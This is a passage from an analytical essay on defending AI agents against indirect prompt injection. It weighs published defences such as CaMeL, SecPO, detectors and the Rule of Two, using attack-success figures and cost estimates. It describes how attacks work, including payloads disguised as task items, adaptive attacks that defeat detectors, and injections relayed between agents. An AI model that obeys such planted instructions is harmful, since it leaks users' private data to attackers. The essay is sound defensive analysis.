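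### Is a rough number better than none?

Supporters of numerical estimates argue that a company judges the risk whenever it deploys an agent, and that using numbers at least lets others challenge the assumptions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines historical rates, incident reports and expert estimates. To test whether its experts were really reviewing the figures, the project gave one of them 12 probabilities, including three it had deliberately falsified along with the reasons for them. A test with one reviewer and three false figures can't establish much, but the idea is good because experts can easily approve a plausible number without checking it.

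Trout and colleagues say nuclear power insurers were rating the risk of incidents accurately by the 1970s despite having very little data. Those insurers relied on engineers who inspected the plants. The comparison with AI agents has limits, because reactor designs don't change every few months and most reactor faults don't come from an opponent who studies the safety measures.

Critics can accept the formula and still object to its inputs. The hostile share is unknown for most channels, and estimates of the loss per success rest on very few cases. Trout and colleagues admit that old data may also mislead, because the length of tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. Attackers may also adapt to the defences, so this year's rate may not hold next year. In the fleet example, varying only the hostile share gives results from 0.2% to 87%, all consistent with the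 evidence, so a single figure such as "22%" can be mistaken for a measurement.

That range may be narrow enough to make a decision. Suppose an untargeted breach costs $200,000 and a new control would halve the number of breaches. With 0.002 to 2.0 expected breaches a year, the control would save between about $200 and $200,000 a year. The owner should buy it if it costs $100 a year, but the average saving can't justify $300,000 a year. Only a price between those limits, such as $20,000, requires a better estimate.

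An owner can choose the safer of two versions of an agent without knowing how many attacks to expect, as long as both read the same material. If one version follows half as many payloads as the other, it will have about half as many breaches, whatever share of that material is hostile.

To decide whether the $20,000 control is worth its cost, the owner could measure the hostile share directly. The control pays for itself if the fleet would otherwise have more than 0.2 breaches a year, or about one hostile item in every 1.25 million. The fleet reads 200,000 items a day, so a scanner could check six million in 30 working days. If it found no hostile items, the true share would probably be below one in two million, which is too low for the control to pay for itself. But a scanner with one false alarm per 1,000 items would produce 6,000 alarms for somebody to review, and it would miss any payload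 it couldn't recognise. The result would also apply only to scattered payloads, because a month of clean emails doesn't rule out a targeted attack the next month.

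## Which defences reduce total exposure, and at what cost?

An agent's owner can lower the expected loss by making the model less likely to follow injected instructions, closing the paths an attack needs, or limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. The owner has little control over how many payloads strangers write.

### Making the model less likely to obey

A better system prompt is the easiest defence to add. Roshan and Nagesh (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, added about 500 tokens of security guidelines to every agent in a multi-agent coding assistant. The success rate of single-message attacks fell from 19.48% to 2.60%. The rate for attacks spread over several exchanges fell by a smaller proportion, from 75.00% to 46.88% (24 to 15 of 32 scenarios). The attacks that still worked tended to disguise a harmful request as ordinary coding work. The attackers seem to have talked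 to the assistant themselves, so these results are better evidence about direct injection than about a payload in a GitHub issue.

A detector screens incoming text and removes or flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including detectors, against AgentDojo's fixed attack and an adaptive attacker that had six rounds to improve each payload. The table shows results for six of the ten on GPT-4o-mini, an old model that follows many injected instructions, so a defence has plenty of room to help.

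| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Restates the user's request in the prompt | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| PIGuard | Detects and removes injections | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | Rewrites text to remove injections | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls to what the request needs | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
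| ROPE | Checks where sensitive values came from | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Plans before reading untrusted text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

The adaptive rate is sometimes lower than the fixed rate because the attacker had to write payloads that differed from its starting examples. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. It also made the agent fail about a third of its ordinary tasks by removing harmless text that the agent needed. The reminder didn't reduce the number of tasks completed, but it stopped few attacks.

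Detectors did worst when the user left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. Adaptive attacks got past PIGuard in 54.2% of these cases, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified the whole task. An attacker can write the payload as one more item on the list, so it looks like what the user asked the agent to read.

Attackers who adapt to a defence do better still. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They tailored their attacks to each defence, using automated methods and a competition with more than 500 participants, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that relied on prompts allowed as few as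 1% of fixed attacks on AgentDojo but more than 95% of adaptive ones. An owner therefore shouldn't rely on a cheap detector to stop an attacker who keeps trying. Such a detector may still help against someone who mails the same payload to thousands of inboxes, since Nasr and colleagues deliberately tested attackers with a lot of computing power.

One of the defences they broke was Meta-SecAlign, which trains a model to answer the user's request and ignore a planted one. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attributes its weakness to training on simple attacks and to a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. That penalty normally protects the model's general abilities, but the original model often obeys injections, so the penalty also discourages the change the defence needs.

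SecPO instead compares the trained model with the original model's behaviour on the same page before anyone added the injection:

target behaviour on the injected page = original behaviour on the clean page

The developer can easily compute this target because they already have the original model and the clean page. For each training example, an attacker model generates eight payloads in each of 30 rounds, and the defended model trains on the most effective of the 240.

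The researchers tested Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 adaptive attacks on each. At least one attack succeeded in 81.3% of cases against the original model, 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% (seven cases) with SecPO. On six tests of ordinary ability, the model averaged 88.9% before SecPO training and 89.1% after. The training took seven hours on eight high-end processors, reusing attacks the researchers had generated for a smaller model.

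This is strong evidence that training can help against adaptive attacks without making the model less capable. But the attackers were automated, and PIPETTE's results suggest that the protection also depends on how varied the training attacks are. Chen and colleagues also assume that the agent knows which text is untrusted and never needs to follow instructions in it. That assumption doesn't hold for a coding agent that has to follow the setup steps in a stranger's README. An owner who rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic usually has to wait for the vendor to train it this way.

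### Closing the paths an attack needs

Meta's Agents Rule of Two allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties: exposure to untrusted input, access to private data, and the power to change things or send data out. The rule therefore works without a model that can recognise an attack.

The coding agent that fixed the login failure had all three properties. Its owner could have let it read only issues written by project members, which would have kept out untrusted text but also bug reports from the public. The owner could have given it a token that covers only the public repository, which would have removed its access to private code. Or the owner could have had it draft a fix for a person to submit, which would have removed its ability to send anything out. Any of these would have stopped the theft of private code, but an agent with the limited token could still damage the public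 repository. If the job needs all three properties, the rule requires human supervision, and the protection depends on how well the person supervises.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent keep all three properties but stops untrusted text from deciding which tools it calls. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison for two separate models, one that plans and one that reads. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting:

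1. The planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, in this case an email address.
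4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the email. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), these labels record a value's sources and who may read it.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the label against a security policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, it sends the message. Otherwise it can ask the user.

A payload in the email can't add a step that forwards the whole inbox, because the planning model never reads the email. The payload could still get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design didn't protect against that, so CaMeL adds the labels and the policy.

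CaMeL's security depends heavily on its policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. The paper also describes a way around the separation. When the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, the planning model wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file said, one tool call at a time. Without policy checks, this let an attacker who controlled the file take over the agent.

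CaMeL's security results are otherwise very good. In tests by Ma and colleagues, adaptive attacks succeeded at most 1.8% of the time on any of five models, and only in travel tasks. Some of those successes may not be real, since *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a travel case where quoting a hotel review word for word counts as a successful attack. However, GPT-5.4-mini completed only 52.6% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 77.2% without it. In another comparison, *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59 and let a few attacks through. CaMeL also ran much more slowly than prompts and filters in tests for *ToolFence* (2026), partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

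CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because its planning model has to write code for tool output it hasn't seen, whereas an ordinary agent can read the output before deciding how to use it. Developers can help by documenting the format of each tool's output and by using a more capable model, which writes better code. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) did both in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which tested five models on 112 industrial tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

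The same researchers found that an injected instruction can pass from one agent to another even when each uses CaMeL. In their example, a coordinating agent gets a list of job applicants from a database agent and asks a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the list to an outside address. The first two agents treat the text as untrusted data. But the coordinator pastes the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user and plans an extra email.

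Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending instructions and untrusted values separately. They tested 949 attack cases on each of the five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and never with the separate channels. The separate channels lowered the completion rate for industrial tasks by another 3.2 points. The attacks were fixed, and none worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The argument for the design is stronger than the benchmark result, because text that never reaches the planning model can't influence it, however well an attacker writes it.

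Limits on outbound traffic close the paths by which data leaves. The owner blocks all connections by default and permits only the addresses that the job needs, using software that the agent can't reconfigure. The evidence for these limits comes mainly from disclosed attacks, many of which would have failed if the agent had had no way to send data out. But the limits have to cover every route, including DNS, images and email. In MATRA's booking-platform example, cutting off the shell's network access didn't lower the risk rating until the owner also restricted email and sanitised web addresses. Approving a domain gives little protection if anyone can rent space on it. The limits also don't stop an attacker from deleting files, since that doesn't require sending data out. They hinder coding agents most, because those agents need documentation and software packages from all over the internet.

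### Limiting the damage

A sandbox confines the agent's programs to an isolated environment, so a malicious command can't reach the rest of the user's computer. It doesn't necessarily protect the accounts the agent uses. A coding agent in a sandbox still needs credentials for GitHub and its model provider, and anyone who steals them can use them from anywhere.

Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in its own small virtual machine. The real API keys stay outside it, and a proxy on the user's computer handles the logins. According to PCQuest, Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found a flaw, CVE-2026-136998, in which a change to a third-party agent kit (an add-on for the agent) could make the product disclose a key to a destination the developer had never approved. The developer got no new request for approval, and the attacker didn't have to break out of the virtual machine.

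The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, in versions from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0. Docker released the fix on 30 November 2026, and the product now enforces each key's approved destinations. Kennedy demonstrated the problem with a test key, and the disclosure doesn't confirm widespread exploitation. An injected agent in a sandbox raises the same problem whenever it can use a powerful key, although this was an ordinary software flaw and not a prompt injection.

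Narrow credentials limit what a stolen or misused key can do. For example, a model provider's key with a low spending cap can't run up a large bill. If each project has its own key, one leak doesn't affect the other projects. The drawback is mostly administrative work, since somebody has to issue the keys and deal with tasks that fail because a key is too restricted.

Some systems enforce such limits for every tool call. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests its system by inserting the malicious tool call directly, as though an attacker already controlled the model. This test is useful because the result doesn't depend on how persuasive a payload is. The paper reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points in interactive use.

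Human approval is the last check before many harmful actions, and it works only if the person reads the request. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 defences, 10 of which rely on people, and list users' willingness and ability to intervene as an open problem. CaMeL's designers also warn about user fatigue. Willison notes that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged, which suggests that expertise doesn't prevent such mistakes. But this is one anecdote about email, and it doesn't show what share of harmful agent requests people would catch.

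People are likely to stop reading approval requests because almost all of them are harmless. The fleet of 1,000 agents in the last section had an expected 0.25 breaches a year. If each agent asks for approval 20 times a day for 250 working days, staff will see five million requests a year. If each breach needs one approval, only about one request in 20 million is part of an attack, so someone who approves everything without looking will almost never be wrong. Asking only before actions that are hard to undo, perhaps once a day per agent, would cut the total to 250,000. Staff would still see about a million harmless requests for each harmful one, but they would have more time to read each request.

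### Combining defences

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google combines most of these methods in Gmail, Docs and its other office products. Google uses fixed rules to sanitise URLs, restrict which tools the agent can use in sequence, and require user confirmation for some actions. It can change these rules quickly when somebody reports a new attack, because this takes a configuration update rather than retraining. Google also uses separate detectors to screen for injections and trains its Gemini model to ignore injected instructions.

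Google learns of new attacks from its own testers, automated tools, outside researchers who earn rewards, and public disclosures. It reproduces each attack, generates variations and uses these to retrain the detectors and the model. It then simulates attacks on its products with and without each new defence. Gavish reports that training has lowered the attacks' success rate without making Gemini less efficient, but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer contributes.

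*Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports results for four defences combined in a multi-agent system: signed messages, cleaning of text that passes between agents, narrow privileges, and monitoring for unusual behaviour. Together they cut the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2% and added 4.7% to the running time. Some of the attacks that still succeeded used payload structures that were new to the cleaning software.

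Adding layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. Three detectors that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss only 0.8% if their mistakes were independent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But a payload that looks like ordinary data could get past all three. An outbound block doesn't depend on how the payload looks, so it is probably a better second layer than another detector.

### How many paths does each defence remove?

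The earlier example had six entry channels and five exits (chat images, the shell, the browser, connected services and public ports), which made 30 possible paths for stealing data. The table applies the main defences to that example.

| Defence | Paths removed | What the attacker can still try |
|---|---|---|
| Training, system prompts and detectors | None | All 30 paths, with a lower chance on each |
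| Rule of Two, by removing private data | All 30 | Damage to whatever the agent can change |
| CaMeL, when the request needs no outside connection | 24 | An image in the agent's reply |
| Outbound block plus an image block | At least 18 | Connected services and public ports |
| Sandbox without network access for the shell | 6 | The other four exits |
| Narrow credentials | None | All 30 paths, with less to steal |
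| Approval before anything leaves | None | Getting a tired person to approve |

Strict designs remove the most paths, but the number of paths removed doesn't measure risk. Training and narrow credentials remove none, and both can still reduce harm. Training could prevent most successful attacks by people who spread fixed payloads widely, and narrow credentials can be the most important defence against a persistent attacker.

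In the last section's example of a targeted attack, the expected loss was $120,000 a year, and a capable attacker had a 60% chance of eventually succeeding. If training halves the attacker's chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of eventual success falls only to about 37%, because the attacker can try many times. The expected loss falls to about $74,000. If narrow credentials instead limit the theft to a tenth of the data and the loss shrinks in proportion, the expected loss falls to $12,000. Even if the attacker tried so often that success was certain, the expected loss would be only $20,000. The figures are invented, and some thefts do most of their damage with the first few records, but the example shows why a company that expects targeted attacks should probably start by limiting what its agents can reach.

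### Are strict designs worth the lost usefulness?

People buy agents for work they don't want to plan in detail, and strict designs make agents less able to do it. Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 41 defences couldn't handle tasks where the agent has to choose its next action from what it reads. Progent's drawbacks looked small in the table above, but Ma and colleagues also tried it on a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. With Progent, GPT-4o-mini completed only 6.7% of them, compared with 46.7% without a defence, and a developer whose agent fails that often will switch the defence off.

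Supporters reply that these defences limit flexibility on purpose. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers from companies and universities who stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks and consider this a good trade. An agent that only sorts support emails into folders doesn't need to run shell commands. The loss of flexibility also seems to be shrinking, since the strongest models lose the least under CaMeL and newer designs can be less restrictive. On the same open-ended benchmark, GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3% of tasks with ROPE, and adaptive attacks succeeded only 2.9% of the time. Several of the researchers who ran that test also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

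The reply is convincing for routine jobs, but less so when a user asks the agent to read a file and follow whatever instructions it contains. In that case, no design can distinguish a legitimate instruction from a planted one just by checking where it came from. Unless the agent is strict enough to refuse or ask for help, it will sometimes obey an attacker.

Users can avoid part of this problem by making more specific requests. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the action open, 63.9% where the user named the action but left some details to outside text, and 43.3% where the user specified everything. The tasks also differed in other ways, so rewording a request might not produce the same drop. Still, a programmer who asks an agent to "deal with the newest issue" lets whoever wrote the issue decide what the agent should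 do. If the programmer instead asks it to fix the login failure in that issue and change only the login code, the software around the model can enforce that limit.
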